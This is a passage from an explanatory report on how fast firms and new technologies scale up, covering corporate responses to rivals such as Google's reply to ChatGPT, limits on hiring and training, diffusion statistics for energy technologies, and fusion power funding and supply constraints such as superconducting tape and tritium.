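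Igami found that established disk-drive makers were slow to adopt new generations of drives. King and Tucci, in a 2002 study cited by Wu and colleagues, found that experience in earlier parts of the same industry made a firm more likely to enter a new part. Both findings can be true if experience makes entry easier and existing sales make it less attractive.

These studies are most useful as a list of things to check when considering a new power plant or an AI-designed device. An electricity company that owns old power stations might hesitate for the reason Igami gives, but its sites and grid connections would still be useful. A turbine maker could gain from any new heat source that needs turbines. Neither case closely resembles that of disk drives, which buyers replaced every few years.

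### Build, buy, license, invest or promise to purchase

A large firm that decides to respond has several ways of doing so, and can combine them.

| Response | Example | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build it in-house | Polaroid opened a $30 million microelectronics laboratory in 1986 | The firm controls the work and keeps the skills | It starts late and may repeat old habits |
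| Buy a company | NCR bought a computer maker in 1953 | It gets a working product and an experienced team | It may reshape the product to suit its old business |
| License the technology | Eli Lilly licensed Genentech's insulin | It can start planning production at once | It still needs factories and skills |
| Take a stake | Google invested about $300 million in Anthropic, reported in early 2023 | It shares in the gains and limits its losses | It has little control |
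| Sign a purchase contract | Google agreed in 2024 to buy power from reactors that Kairos Power plans to build | The developer can show lenders a future customer | The buyer gets nothing if the plant is never finished |

A large firm that buys or licenses a technology saves the time it would take to invent it, but someone still has to expand production. If two large firms compete to buy the only start-up with a working device, they raise its price without adding any devices. A stake or a purchase contract can increase output by paying for a plant that nobody would otherwise finance. Several companies have taken stakes in fusion developers for this reason.

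A licence also lets a newcomer compete with an established firm using that firm's own technology. RCA's engineers developed a portable transistor radio in the mid-1950s, but the company saw little reason to sell it. Sony entered the American market with small radios that used technology licensed from RCA, and RCA struggled to match them.

Established firms can also join forces. Cozzolino and Rothaermel (2018) argue that this is their best option when a radical new technology replaces their manufacturing, distribution and sales, because none can then rely on its old strengths to compete with newcomers.

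### Google's response to ChatGPT

Google faced a rival's working product when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, in 2017, and the company had shown its own conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021, but it hadn't yet released a chatbot to the general public.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
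| December 2022 | Google's management declares a "code red", the New York Times reports |
| February 2023 | Google announces its chatbot, Bard; an error in the publicity helps wipe about $100 billion off its parent company's value in a day |
| 21 March 2023 | Google opens Bard to users in the United States and Britain |
| April 2023 | Google merges its two main AI laboratories |
| December 2023 | Google announces Gemini, a new family of models |
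| August 2024 | An experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Pro takes first place in Chatbot Arena, a widely used public ranking |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro takes first place in the same ranking |
| November 2025 | Google releases Gemini 3; two weeks later OpenAI's chief executive declares a "code red" of his own |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon takes first place in the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index |

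Google took 16 weeks to release a rival product, a year to announce a new family of models, and 20 months to reach the top of a major ranking. It has since stayed near the top, but without a secure lead. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked its newer Gemini 4 Neon third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Google seemed to have the motive for delay that Igami describes, because a chatbot that answers a question directly gives users less reason to click on advertisements. Executives also told staff that mistakes would harm Google's reputation more than a start-up's. Yet Google's revenue from search advertising grew from about $162 billion in 2022 to $198 billion in 2024. It is unclear how much either worry delayed the original release.

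The 16 weeks are close to a best case. Google already had the research, specialised chips, data centres and billions of users, and it could copy software at almost no cost. It also had the staff, and was moving employees to AI work even as it announced 12,000 job cuts in January 2023, during the emergency. A company that has to make a physical product in a new field usually has to hire, which takes longer.

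### Penrose's limit on growth

In *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), the economist Edith Penrose argued that a firm's supply of experienced managers limits how fast it can expand, even when money and customers are plentiful. Managers have to know the firm and one another to work well as a team. New managers can gain this knowledge only on the job, from experienced colleagues who have less time for other work while they teach.

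A simple calculation shows how this sets a growth rate. If each manager spends a share *s* of the year on training, and each recruit takes up *h* years of a manager's time, the number of managers grows each year by

growth rate = s / h

If managers spend a fifth of their time on training, and each recruit takes 0.4 years of a manager's time to train, the team grows by 50% a year and doubles in 1.7 years. This assumes that recruits can soon train others. The firm could double its team in one year if managers spent two-fifths of their time on training, but that would leave them only three-fifths to run the business.

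If Penrose was right, a firm that grows unusually fast in one period should slow down in the next while it absorbs its new managers. Lockett, Wiklund, Davidsson and Girma (2011) found this pattern in Swedish firms that grew by hiring. Growth through acquisitions was followed by faster internal growth, perhaps because a purchased company brings its own management team. Part of the slowdown after hiring could occur simply because firms often follow an exceptionally good year with a more ordinary one.

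The growth of wartime aircraft makers suggests that there is a real but fairly high limit on how fast firms can hire. The five largest almost doubled their average workforce every year for five years despite a shortage of managers, but the government paid for the resulting inefficiency.

### Workers who can learn in weeks

Amazon's expansion in 2020 shows how fast a private company can hire for work that takes little training. Amazon added 427,300 employees between January and October, or about 1,400 a day, The New York Times reported. Its workforce rose from 798,000 at the end of 2019 to about 1.3 million a year later, an increase of 63%. Growth slowed to 24% in 2021, and the workforce shrank in 2022, when Amazon said it had too many warehouse staff.

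Amazon already had a standard way of running a warehouse, so new employees could start after brief training. It also temporarily paid an extra $2 an hour, on top of a starting wage of at least $15. Emanuel and Harrington's *The Payoffs of Higher Pay* estimated that a 1% rise in pay at a large American retailer increased recruitment by 3.2–4.2%. At that rate, Amazon's 13% rise would have increased recruitment by roughly half. But American unemployment reached almost 15% in April 2020, and a firm expanding in a tighter labour market would have to pay more for the same result.

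Keeping workers was harder. The New York Times later reported that turnover among Amazon's hourly staff was about 150% a year, even before the pandemic. Turnover among construction workers at Hanford was higher still, at an annualized rate of 240%.

Employers can also change a job so that it takes less time to learn. During the Second World War the US government ran Training Within Industry, a programme of short courses for factory supervisors. Its best-known course took ten hours and taught supervisors to break a job into steps, demonstrate each one, watch the worker try it, and check progress afterwards. One of the programme's early tasks was to relieve a shortage of lens grinders, who normally trained for about five years. Its staff separated the few difficult operations from the many simple ones, so that new workers could learn a single operation within months.

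The programme got round part of Penrose's limit by having a small central staff train instructors, who trained supervisors, who trained workers. By 1945 it had certified about 1.75 million people at more than 16,000 plants. In its final survey, every participating plant reported cutting training time by at least a quarter, though plants that had chosen to take part may have judged the training generously. Bianchi and Giorcelli (2022) provide stronger evidence. They used records of all 11,575 firms that applied and found that the training improved performance for years afterwards.

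Dividing skilled work into simple steps is worthwhile only when a factory repeats the same steps many times. Building the first few units of a new machine still requires people who can solve problems that nobody has written instructions for.

### Engineers and technicians who take years

Slow training can delay staffing even when an employer has plenty of applicants. In August 1981 President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers, most of those in the country. Tens of thousands of people applied to replace them. The government expected to restore normal staffing in about two years, but it took closer to ten. Trainees needed years of supervised practice, and the experienced controllers who could supervise them were also needed to direct aircraft. Higher pay could have done little to speed up training, although better conditions might have kept more controllers from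 leaving.

The same delay affects other skilled trades, such as electricians. Engineers need a degree of about four years and then practical experience. The economist Richard Freeman showed in the 1970s that high engineering salaries drew more students into the subject, who then graduated together and pushed salaries down. A pay rise therefore adds few new engineers for at least four years, and the shortage may be over by then.

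A company can hire engineers from other firms or retrain people from related fields. DuPont built the Hanford plutonium plant with engineers from its chemical business. One firm can grow very quickly this way, but when a whole industry tries it, much of the extra money goes into higher salaries. Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that increases in US government research spending had substantially raised the pay of scientists and engineers, and that estimates ignoring this could overstate the effect of such spending by 30–50%.

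A company can staff a warehouse within weeks by raising pay if enough people nearby want work. With specialists, higher pay mainly affects which employer they work for until new ones finish training. A company that expects to need thousands of technicians in five years would have to start training them before it knew whether its first plant worked, and accept that it might never need some of them.

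## Statistical studies of how quickly new technologies spread

Statistical studies cover many technologies, including slow and uneventful cases that histories of famous programmes such as Apollo leave out. The average times they report are far longer than any wartime timetable. One study found an average of 45 years from invention to adoption, and another found a median of 32 years from invention to wide use. How these figures apply to a newly proven device depends on the starting point the researchers chose and how much buyers wanted the product.

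### The S-shaped curve

Sales of a successful product usually start slowly, speed up, and level off once most potential buyers have one. A graph of the share of people who use it looks like a stretched S. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches fitted curves of this kind to American farmers' adoption of hybrid maize. The usual formula is

share = M / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here M is the level at which the share stops rising, t₀ is the year when the share reaches half of M, and k sets the speed. While the share is tiny, it grows almost exponentially at a rate of k. By the halfway point, the growth rate has fallen to k/2.

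Suppose use of a product grows by 25% a year at first, so that k is 0.22. Use then takes about 21 years to rise from 0.1% of its final level to 10%, and another 20 to rise from 10% to 90%. The product looks like a niche product for the first two decades, even though it is spreading at the expected rate.

The curve describes the past better than it predicts the future, because nobody knows M until growth stops. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito also found that the curve fits badly when researchers measure how much people use a technology, not just whether they have it. Telephone ownership levels off, for example, but owners can keep making more calls.

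### Adoption lags across countries

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. In the 2008 version of the paper, the average was 47 years and the median was 35, so some very late adopters pull the average up.

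The study inferred each adoption date from the shape of a country's curve for quantities such as tons of shipping, allowing for differences in income. In its model, use of a technology rises steeply soon after adoption and then settles into a steadier trend, so a country whose curve is still steep must have started late. The study took the general shape from American data and then found the starting date that best fitted each country. This gave usable dates for 836 of 1,278 combinations of country and technology. Most of the others gave adoption dates more than ten years before the technology was invented.

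Comin and Hobijn date steam and motor ships to 1788 and estimate that they were adopted in 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The average adoption lag across 166 countries therefore depends heavily on how long poorer countries waited, and is a poor guide to how soon the first rich country will use a new technology.

### Are the lags getting shorter?

Comin and Hobijn found that for each decade later a technology was invented, the delay between its invention and its adoption by countries was 4.3 years shorter. The trend was almost as strong before 1950 as after, so it began long before digital technology.

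*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the method to 31 technologies and 139 countries. The average lag was 41 years, with wide variation.

| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Telephones | 1876 | 51 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
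| Wind power | 1978 | 23 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Digital technologies have spread fastest, but the data overstate their speed. The figures end in 2023, so the longest lag that could be measured for 4G is 14 years. They also count everyone within reach of a 4G signal, whether or not they use it. And phone companies could often put the new equipment on masts they already had.

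The acceleration is also weaker in rich countries. In advanced economies, the lag falls by 0.68% for each year later that a technology was invented, or by about half over a century. In developing economies, it falls by about 70% over a century. Much of the overall improvement therefore comes from poorer countries catching up.

Energy technologies have not spread the way digital ones have. Solar power took longer to spread than the telephone, and electric cars took about as long as petrol cars had. Lags for physical products may be shrinking, but these figures don't justify expecting power plants to spread as fast as phone networks.

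### Energy technologies from invention to wide use

In *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) measured the time 13 energy technologies and consumer products took to go from a first laboratory test to wide use. They defined wide use as 20% of either the highest number ever in use or the highest capacity ever installed. For most technologies, they looked at one country that was an important early market.

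The median was 32 years, split about evenly between the time before a product went on sale and the time after. Flat-screen televisions were fastest, at 20 years, and cars slowest, at 69. Products that replaced something similar took a median of 27 years, compared with 35.5 for products that created a new market. The four ways of generating electricity took a median of 43 years.

| Technology and country | Invention | First commercial use | Wide use | Total years |
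|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, France | 1941 | 1959 | 1980 | 39 |
| Wind power, Denmark | 1957 | 1979 | 1997 | 40 |
| Efficient gas plants, Britain | 1949 | 1990 | 1995 | 46 |
| Solar power, Germany | 1954 | 1991 | 2009 | 55 |

The gas plants took only five years to spread in Britain once they arrived. Larger plants of the same type had been on sale elsewhere since 1970, but a European rule restricted burning gas for electricity from 1975 to 1990. Most of the 46 years therefore had little to do with construction speed.

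All 13 technologies were successes, because Gross and colleagues left out products that failed. The definition of wide use also makes technologies that are still growing seem to spread faster than they do. Germany has installed far more solar power since the study, so the same 20% rule would now date wide use there later than 2009. The sample counts LED lights at 24 years, although they had not yet reached the threshold in Britain.

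Gert Jan Kramer and Martin Haigh, who worked on Shell's energy scenarios, studied the world's whole energy supply in a 2009 Nature article. As Gross and colleagues summarise it, new energy sources grew by about 25% a year in their early decades. Once a source supplied about 1% of the world's energy, it grew by a similar amount each year rather than a similar percentage.

Shell's *Growing pains* (2009) explains that Kramer and Haigh were examining critics' charge that the energy transition in one of the company's scenarios was too slow. They had a professional interest in the answer, but other researchers can check historical growth rates. Solar power has since departed from the pattern. World capacity grew from about 40 gigawatts in 2010 to about 2,200 in 2024, or 33% a year, and annual additions were still rising steeply after solar passed 1% of the world's energy.

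### The early phase before mass production

Engineers and early customers usually spend years trying out designs before an industry begins to grow quickly. *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies* (Bento and Wilson, 2016) estimates the length of this phase for 16 technologies. In its main estimates, the phase begins when manufacturers start making a product in series and ends when 2.5% of potential users have it.

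The phase lasted 22 years on average. Stationary steam engines took 85, and without them the average falls to about 18. Three technologies linked to the Second World War were among the fastest: a method of refining oil took 4 years, jet aircraft 7 and nuclear power 13. The phase averaged 17 years for technologies that could easily replace an existing one and 31 for those that needed new infrastructure or habits. That comparison is only suggestive, because there were so few cases and deciding which technologies were easy replacements was subjective.

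Bento and Wilson found no clear sign that the early phase was shorter for recent technologies. Countries may now copy one another faster, while the first country may be no faster than before at turning a device into an industry.

Manufacturers also learn in the early years how big a machine should be. Wilson (2012), in *Up-scaling, formative phases, and learning in the historical diffusion of energy technologies*, found that larger units usually came only after long experimentation with many smaller ones. A developer that goes straight from one demonstration to a full-size commercial plant skips much of that experience.

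### How the start date changes the answer

The measured time for a technology to spread depends heavily on which start and end points researchers choose, as wind power shows. These five figures come from Bento and Wilson, Gross and colleagues, and Fink and colleagues.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Years |
|---|---|---|
| First turbine to make electricity, 1887 | Largest yearly fall in cost, 2002 | 115 |
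| Early Danish turbine, 1957 | 20% of peak Danish capacity, 1997 | 40 |
| First reliable multi-megawatt turbine, 1978 | Estimated adoption, average of 32 countries | 23 |
| First commercial use in Denmark, 1979 | 20% of peak Danish capacity, 1997 | 18 |
| First serial production in Denmark, 1977 | 2.5% of the potential Danish market, 1992 | 15 |

All five are defensible, so people can cite the first to argue that energy technologies take a century to spread, or the last to argue that they spread faster.

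For a device that has just been shown to work, measuring from the laboratory prototype usually gives the closest comparison. The 55 years that solar took in Germany are counted from Bell Laboratories' silicon solar cell of 1954, which clearly worked. Nuclear power is an exception, because its count starts in 1941, a year before the first reactor ran.

### Ordinary growth and emergency growth

Green hydrogen is made by splitting water with renewable electricity. The technology works, but the industry is small. *Probabilistic feasibility space of scaling up green hydrogen supply* (Odenweller, Ueckerdt and colleagues, 2022) simulates thousands of S-curves for electrolysers, the machines that split the water. In its ordinary case, electrolysers spread about as fast as wind and solar power have.

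Even at that pace, hydrogen would probably supply less than 1% of final energy until 2030 in the European Union and until 2035 worldwide, according to the abstract in the University of Melbourne's *Scaling up green hydrogen supply*. heise online's *Green hydrogen could cover only one per cent of the world's energy* gives a range for 2040 of 3.2–11.2% in the EU and 0.7–3.3% worldwide. In the same article, Ueckerdt argues that emergency policies similar to wartime mobilisation could produce much faster growth.

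Carbon Brief's *Can green hydrogen grow fast enough for 1.5C?* explains that electrolyser capacity would have to double every year after 2024 to meet a 2030 target. No energy technology has grown that fast, but American output of military aircraft did during the Second World War. After six years on this emergency path, capacity would be 64 times its starting level, compared with 5.6 times if it grew by 33% a year, solar's recent average.

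If both paths level off at the same point, the gap between them eventually closes. On an S-curve, going from 0.1% of the final level to half of it takes 24 years at solar's rate and 10 years if capacity initially doubles every year. In this example, an emergency effort reaches the halfway point 14 years sooner.

In *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap*, Odenweller and Ueckerdt tracked 190 projects and found that developers had finished only 7% of the capacity announced for 2023 on schedule. They point to high costs and investment risks as reasons for the delays. Growth at emergency speed would need a buyer willing to pay those costs, as governments did for wartime aircraft.

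### Do small, repeated units spread faster?

The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg argues that the kind of product matters more than the money behind it. *Four Ways to Scale Up* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) recommends building large things from many copies of a small, standard unit. Builders learn from each copy and improve the next. Each unit also starts working as soon as it is finished, while a reactor that is 95% complete produces nothing. Tesla, for example, was making products at its Nevada battery factory when only a small part of the planned building existed.

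Offshore wind is one of his main examples. The London Array, with 175 turbines, took about two years to build. The Walney Extension, with slightly more capacity, took less than a year. But Walney had only 87 turbines, which were about twice as powerful on average, so part of the gain in speed came from using bigger turbines.

For contrast, Flyvbjerg describes Monju, a Japanese prototype reactor designed to produce more fuel than it used. It opened in 1995, caught fire within months, and reportedly generated electricity for only one hour. The government gave up on it in 2016 after spending $12 billion. Monju is weak evidence about proven technologies because its design was still experimental. Flyvbjerg chose all these cases as illustrations, so they can't show how often small units do better.

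Bento and Wilson's data don't support the claim that small technologies get through the early phase faster. The small technologies in their sample took 24 years on average and the large ones 22. Their published dividing line of one megawatt must be a mistake, since far more than the four technologies in their small group fall below it. In a cruder comparison of their figures, five large technologies (coal plants, gas plants, reactors, jet aircraft and oil-refining units) averaged 12 years, while seven small ones (bicycles, electric bicycles, motorcycles, cars, washing machines, light bulbs and mobile phones) averaged 22. Wartime demand helped three of the five large technologies, so size probably wasn't the reason they were faster.

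Solar panels and nuclear reactors make a better test because both produce electricity. Nuclear power spread faster at first, supplying about 7% of the world's electricity by the late 1970s, about 35 years after the first reactor ran. Solar power reached the same share in 2024, 70 years after the first silicon cell. For most of that time, solar panels were easy to copy but too expensive for ordinary power supply.

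Solar power later began growing faster than nuclear power. Nuclear's share of the world's electricity peaked at about 17.5% in 1996 and has since fallen to about 9%. Solar panels became roughly 90% cheaper between 2010 and 2020, and in 2024 solar generation grew by about twice as much as nuclear generation had in its best year. Small units seem to have helped most once factories could make them cheaply.

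Large units can also spread quickly, as nuclear reactors did in France. In March 1974, a few months after oil prices had quadrupled, the French government decided to get most of the country's electricity from nuclear power. The state-owned utility, EDF, ordered batches of nearly identical reactors, based on an American design that already worked. Nuclear power's share of French electricity rose from about 8% in 1974 to about 65% in 1985 and 75% in 1990.

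EDF later took far longer to build a single reactor. It began work on Flamanville 3 in 2007, planned to finish in 2012, and connected it to the grid in December 2024, at about four times the original cost estimate. Olkiluoto 3 in Finland, which used the same new design, took from 2005 to 2023. By then the suppliers had lost much of their experience, the design was more complicated, and safety rules were stricter. The United Arab Emirates, by contrast, began building the first of four identical reactors in 2012 and was getting about a quarter of its electricity from them by 2024.

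These cases support half of Flyvbjerg's argument. Repeating a settled design seems to matter more than making it small. Even with repetition, though, later French reactors cost more per unit of capacity than earlier ones.

### Do the averages apply to a proven, profitable technology?

These averages may overstate how long a breakthrough that is profitable from the start would take to spread. Many of the technologies worked for decades before they were worth buying, and some had weak demand even then. The figures therefore include both the time needed to make a product attractive and the time needed to produce it. A device that is profitable from the start would avoid most of the time needed to make it attractive.

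Several results support this objection. British gas plants spread in five years once companies were free to build them. Video recorders took 8 years to go from first sale to wide use, after an earlier phase that lasted 19 years. The technologies with wartime customers had short early phases. However, the samples leave out technologies that never spread, and an investor can't know in advance whether a new device will spread.

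Profitable technologies can still be delayed. The IEA lists long investment timelines, incompatible infrastructure and conflicts between landlords and tenants among the reasons proven building materials spread slowly. It also expects the outlook for small nuclear reactors to depend on whether communities welcome them.

Delays in connecting to the grid can hold back even cheap power plants. Solar panels became much cheaper between 2008 and 2023, but connecting new projects took longer. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American project completed in 2023 had taken nearly five years from requesting a grid connection to selling electricity, up from less than two years in 2008.

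Existing equipment causes a longer delay, because old units often have to wear out before new technology replaces them, as in Mercure's model. If the old units are spread evenly by age and every replacement uses the new technology, half the stock changes over in half a lifetime. That is 25 years for power stations that last 50, and seven or eight for cars that last 15. Rapidly growing demand shortens the delay, because new plants can serve new customers without replacing old plants.

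Even the British gas plants fit this reply. They used a familiar fuel and connected to an existing grid, and the newly opened electricity market let companies build them. A profitable device that fits into existing systems as easily could plausibly spread within five to ten years of going on sale. The 18 to 21 years that wind, solar and nuclear power took after their first commercial use are a better starting estimate for a new kind of power plant that needs its own suppliers, safety rules and grid connections.

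## Fusion power: what has been committed so far and a worked timetable

In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility (NIF) showed that the physics of fusion works by passing scientific breakeven, the point at which a fusion reaction releases more energy than the machine delivered to the fuel to start it. But no machine has produced more electricity than it used, so fusion power is not yet a proven technology. Investors have still put more than $15 billion into fusion companies, some of which have already sold electricity in advance from plants they have not yet built.

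### From breakeven to electricity

NIF fires 192 laser beams at a target about the size of a pencil eraser. On 5 December 2022 the beams delivered 2.05 megajoules (MJ) and the fuel released 3.15 MJ, according to OKdiario's *California fires the world’s largest energy laser at a target*. In April 2025 a better target released a record 8.6 MJ from 2.08 MJ, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs the facility. The gain, or Q, is the energy released divided by the energy delivered, and it rose from 1.5 to 4.1 between the two shots.

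Q leaves out the electricity that powers the lasers, roughly 300 MJ a shot. A turbine that turned 40% of the heat from the record shot into electricity would supply 3.4 MJ, about 1% of what the lasers used.

The gain a power plant needs depends mostly on how efficiently it heats its fuel. Suppose a share *e* of the electricity used for heating reaches the fuel, and turbines turn a share η of all the heat back into electricity. Each unit of energy delivered costs 1/*e* units of electricity and produces Q + 1 units of heat. The plant therefore recovers the electricity it spent on heating when

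Q = 1/(η · e) − 1

With η at 40%, the required gains are:

| Heating equipment | Efficiency *e* | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| NIF's lasers | 0.7% | 360 |
| A laser with 10% efficiency | 10% | 24 |
| Heaters for a magnetic machine, at 50% efficiency | 50% | 4 |

A commercial power plant needs a higher gain because its pumps and refrigerators also use power, and it must have electricity left to sell. NIF's lasers are inefficient partly because engineers designed them in the 1990s for weapons research, where saving electricity hardly mattered.

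A laser plant would also have to fire 5 to 20 times a second, whereas NIF fires about once a day. At ten shots a second, it would use 864,000 precisely made targets a day. Its optics would have to survive repeated firing. NIF's director, Brunton (2026), reported in *National Ignition Facility Update* that growing damage to the optics had forced a temporary limit on laser energy.

Most of the private money has gone to machines that use magnets instead. The best funded is SPARC, which Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) is building in Massachusetts. SPARC is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets hold a plasma, or gas of charged particles, at more than 100 million degrees. In an article on the company's site, *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, Shankland (2026) writes that SPARC's designers aim for a gain above 10.

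SPARC has no turbine, so even a complete success would not prove that fusion can supply electricity. That proof would have to come from ARC, the first power plant planned by Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026), which expects it to produce 1.1 gigawatts of fusion power and deliver 400 megawatts (MW) of electricity to the grid.

### Did ignition bring in the money?

Yearly totals show that investment in fusion companies responded more slowly to NIF's result than Pedro Velarde, who directs a Spanish fusion institute, suggested. He told ABC Color that private investment had soared since the result (*La fusión nuclear acelera impulsada por la inversión privada*, 2026). The totals come from the Fusion Industry Association's survey *The global fusion industry in 2025* (2025) and its 2026 successor, and include some public grants to companies.

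| Survey year, ending around July | New funding | Events |
|---|---|---|
| All years to 2021 | $1.9 billion | – |
| 2022 | $2.9 billion | CFS raises $1.8 billion |
| 2023 | $1.4 billion | NIF passes breakeven |
| 2024 | $0.9 billion | – |
| 2025 | $2.6 billion | Pacific Fusion raises $900 million |
| 2026 | $4.5 billion | Four companies raise $450 million or more each |

Funding halved in the year of the breakthrough and fell again the following year. Nuclear News' *FIA publishes “snapshot in time” fusion industry report* (2024) noted that by July 2024 the press was reporting a second year of slowing growth.

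CFS raised its $1.8 billion after a different success, a 2021 test with MIT of a large magnet made from high-temperature superconductor, which needs less extreme cold than older superconductors. Shankland says this test led investors to commit the money. Experts who reviewed SPARC had expected the plasma to behave as intended but doubted that anyone could build the magnets. The test removed that doubt, which had given investors a reason to wait. NIF's result resolved a question that mattered less to investors in magnetic machines.

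The fall after 2022 doesn't prove that ignition had no effect, because interest rates were rising and start-ups in many industries found it harder to raise money. Some investors eventually backed NIF's own method. Inertia Enterprises (2026) announced a licence for nearly 200 of the laboratory's patents soon after raising $450 million, more than three years after the breakthrough.

The record year to July 2026 is also a little less impressive than it looks. The association counted money raised by companies preparing to list on the stock market for the first time, including two that had received hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Fusion industry attracts record annual funding of $4.48bn* (2026). Demand from data centres probably helped too, since their operators want large amounts of steady power.

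### What companies and governments have committed

CFS raised another $1 billion on 30 July 2026, after the survey closed. This brought its total to $4 billion, which the company says is about 30% of all the money the industry has raised. The new investors included pension funds and sovereign wealth funds, according to Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*. At that point SPARC was about 80% complete.

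Khaleej Times' *US fusion firm orders record 10,000km of superconducting tape from Japan’s Fujikura* (2026) reported that the machine was nearly finished by the end of September and that the company planned to switch it on in 2027. The company hopes to reach breakeven that same year, after a period of weaker test pulses. It originally aimed for 2025.

CFS and several rivals have already chosen sites or customers for their first plants.

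| Developer | First plant | Target date | Customer or partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion | Washington State | 2028 | Microsoft |
| CFS | 400 MW, Virginia | Early 2030s | Google and Eni, for over half the output |
| Type One Energy | 400 MW, Tennessee | 2034 | Tennessee Valley Authority, which owns the site |
| Starlight Engine | Demonstration plant, Japan | 2030s | 57 companies, including Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and Nippon Steel |

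Mynavi News' *核融合発電の商用化へ日本製鉄、三菱重工など57社が連携* (2026) reports that the Japanese project has raised ¥8.6 billion from outside investors, a small sum compared with the cost of building a power plant. Its partners include the steelmakers, builders and utilities that would have to build it.

Five fusion companies had a power purchase contract or similar commitment by July 2026, and six had agreed on a site, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026). These contracts can help persuade lenders, but they are weak evidence that the plants will work, because the buyer risks little if no electricity arrives. Google and Eni also own shares in CFS, so they have a second reason to help it.

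Governments have spent at least as much on fusion as private investors. Between 2022 and 2025, China spent €6.94 billion, of which €5.45 billion was public, and the United States spent €7.38 billion, of which €2.41 billion was private, according to *F4E publishes the first Global Fusion Energy Trends report* (2026) by Fusion for Energy, the European Union's fusion agency. Estimates of Chinese spending are uncertain, and Power Magazine puts public and government-directed investment there at $6.5–13 billion. China has also set up a state-owned fusion company with €1.9 billion of capital, according to Fusion for Energy (2025), and Chinese officials want an industrial prototype by 2035.

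The US government has also begun to take stakes in fusion companies. In October 2026 it agreed to give CFS $85 million for chips and power electronics in return for shares, according to UA.News' *CFS to receive $85 million for fusion energy chips*.

These commitments do not amount to a crash programme. Fusion for Energy found just over €20 billion of fusion funding across China, the United States, the EU, Japan and Britain over four years, or about €5 billion a year. If the United States alone spent the same share of GDP today as it did on Apollo at its peak, it would spend about $122 billion a year.

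Public projects also have later dates. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, will cost €18–22 billion to build and should start using full fusion fuel by 2039, according to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026). In early December 2026 the European Commission proposed two further experimental machines. The physicist José Manuel Perlado told ABC Color that they could be ready between 2034 and 2036 and that grid-connected power plants would take another four or five years.

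Companies are more optimistic. Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) reports that 71% of companies in the 2026 survey expected the first plant to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s. In 2021, over two-thirds had expected this to happen in the 2030s. These companies have to attract investors, so their forecasts are not independent. Nuno Loureiro, then director of MIT's fusion centre, called it an "open question" whether fusion could be commercially viable by the early 2030s.

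They also need more money. Companies in the 2026 survey said they would each need between $100 million and $10.9 billion to make a plant commercially viable, averaging $2.7 billion. In the 2025 survey, the estimates added up to more than $77 billion. The association described that total as the cost for every company it surveyed, but only 29 of the 53 had answered the question.

### What would limit the second plant and the hundredth

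Once one plant works, other developers could copy it only as fast as they could obtain parts, fuel and permission.

The strongest magnets use a thin, brittle superconducting tape that few firms can make. In September 2026 CFS ordered 10,000 km of it from the Japanese company Fujikura, about twice the amount in SPARC. CFS won't say how much each ARC plant needs. The German company Proxima Fusion, which is developing a twisted magnetic machine called a stellarator, expects to use 20,000 km in its demonstrator and 40,000 km in each power plant. UA.News' *Proxima Fusion explores superconducting tape production in Germany* describes a possible €140 million factory that could make 5,000 km a year by 2030, so one Proxima power plant would take eight years of its output.

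More factories could solve this problem fairly cheaply. At the same price, enough capacity to supply one Proxima plant a year would cost about €1.1 billion. But somebody has to order the factories several years in advance, before the first plant has run.

The tape also contains rare-earth elements such as yttrium. China mines about 69% of the world's rare earths and introduced export controls on yttrium in 2025. But 40,000 km of tape contains less than 300 kg of yttrium, if the tape is 4 mm wide and its superconducting layer is 2 micrometres thick. Manufacturers need more than this because they waste some of the material, but a political dispute is still more likely than a physical shortage to interrupt supply.

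**Tritium.** Most designs fuse two forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium. Deuterium comes from water, but tritium is radioactive and very rare. The world's civilian stock is perhaps 25–30 kg, mostly from Canadian reactors. A plant with 1.1 gigawatts of fusion power, running 90% of the time, would burn about 55 kg a year.

Each plant therefore has to make its own tritium by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which produces tritium when neutrons hit it. Every fusion reaction uses one tritium atom and releases one neutron. Some neutrons escape or hit the wrong material, so designers add beryllium or lead, which release extra neutrons. Enlit, an energy-industry publisher, lists capturing the tritium at high temperature among the unsolved engineering tasks. Nobody has yet run a complete breeding system on a fusion machine.

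A new plant also needs a starting stock of tritium, because the plasma burns only a small part of its fuel on each pass and the rest has to circulate. Estimates range from about 1 kg to more than 10 kg. The table shows how long one plant would take to produce enough spare tritium to start another. The surplus is what remains after losses and radioactive decay, as a share of the tritium the plant burns.

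| Surplus | Spare tritium a year | Time to start another plant with 1 kg | Time to start another plant with 5 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.55 kg | 1.8 years | 9 years |
| 5% | 2.8 kg | 4 months | 1.8 years |
| 10% | 5.5 kg | 2 months | 11 months |

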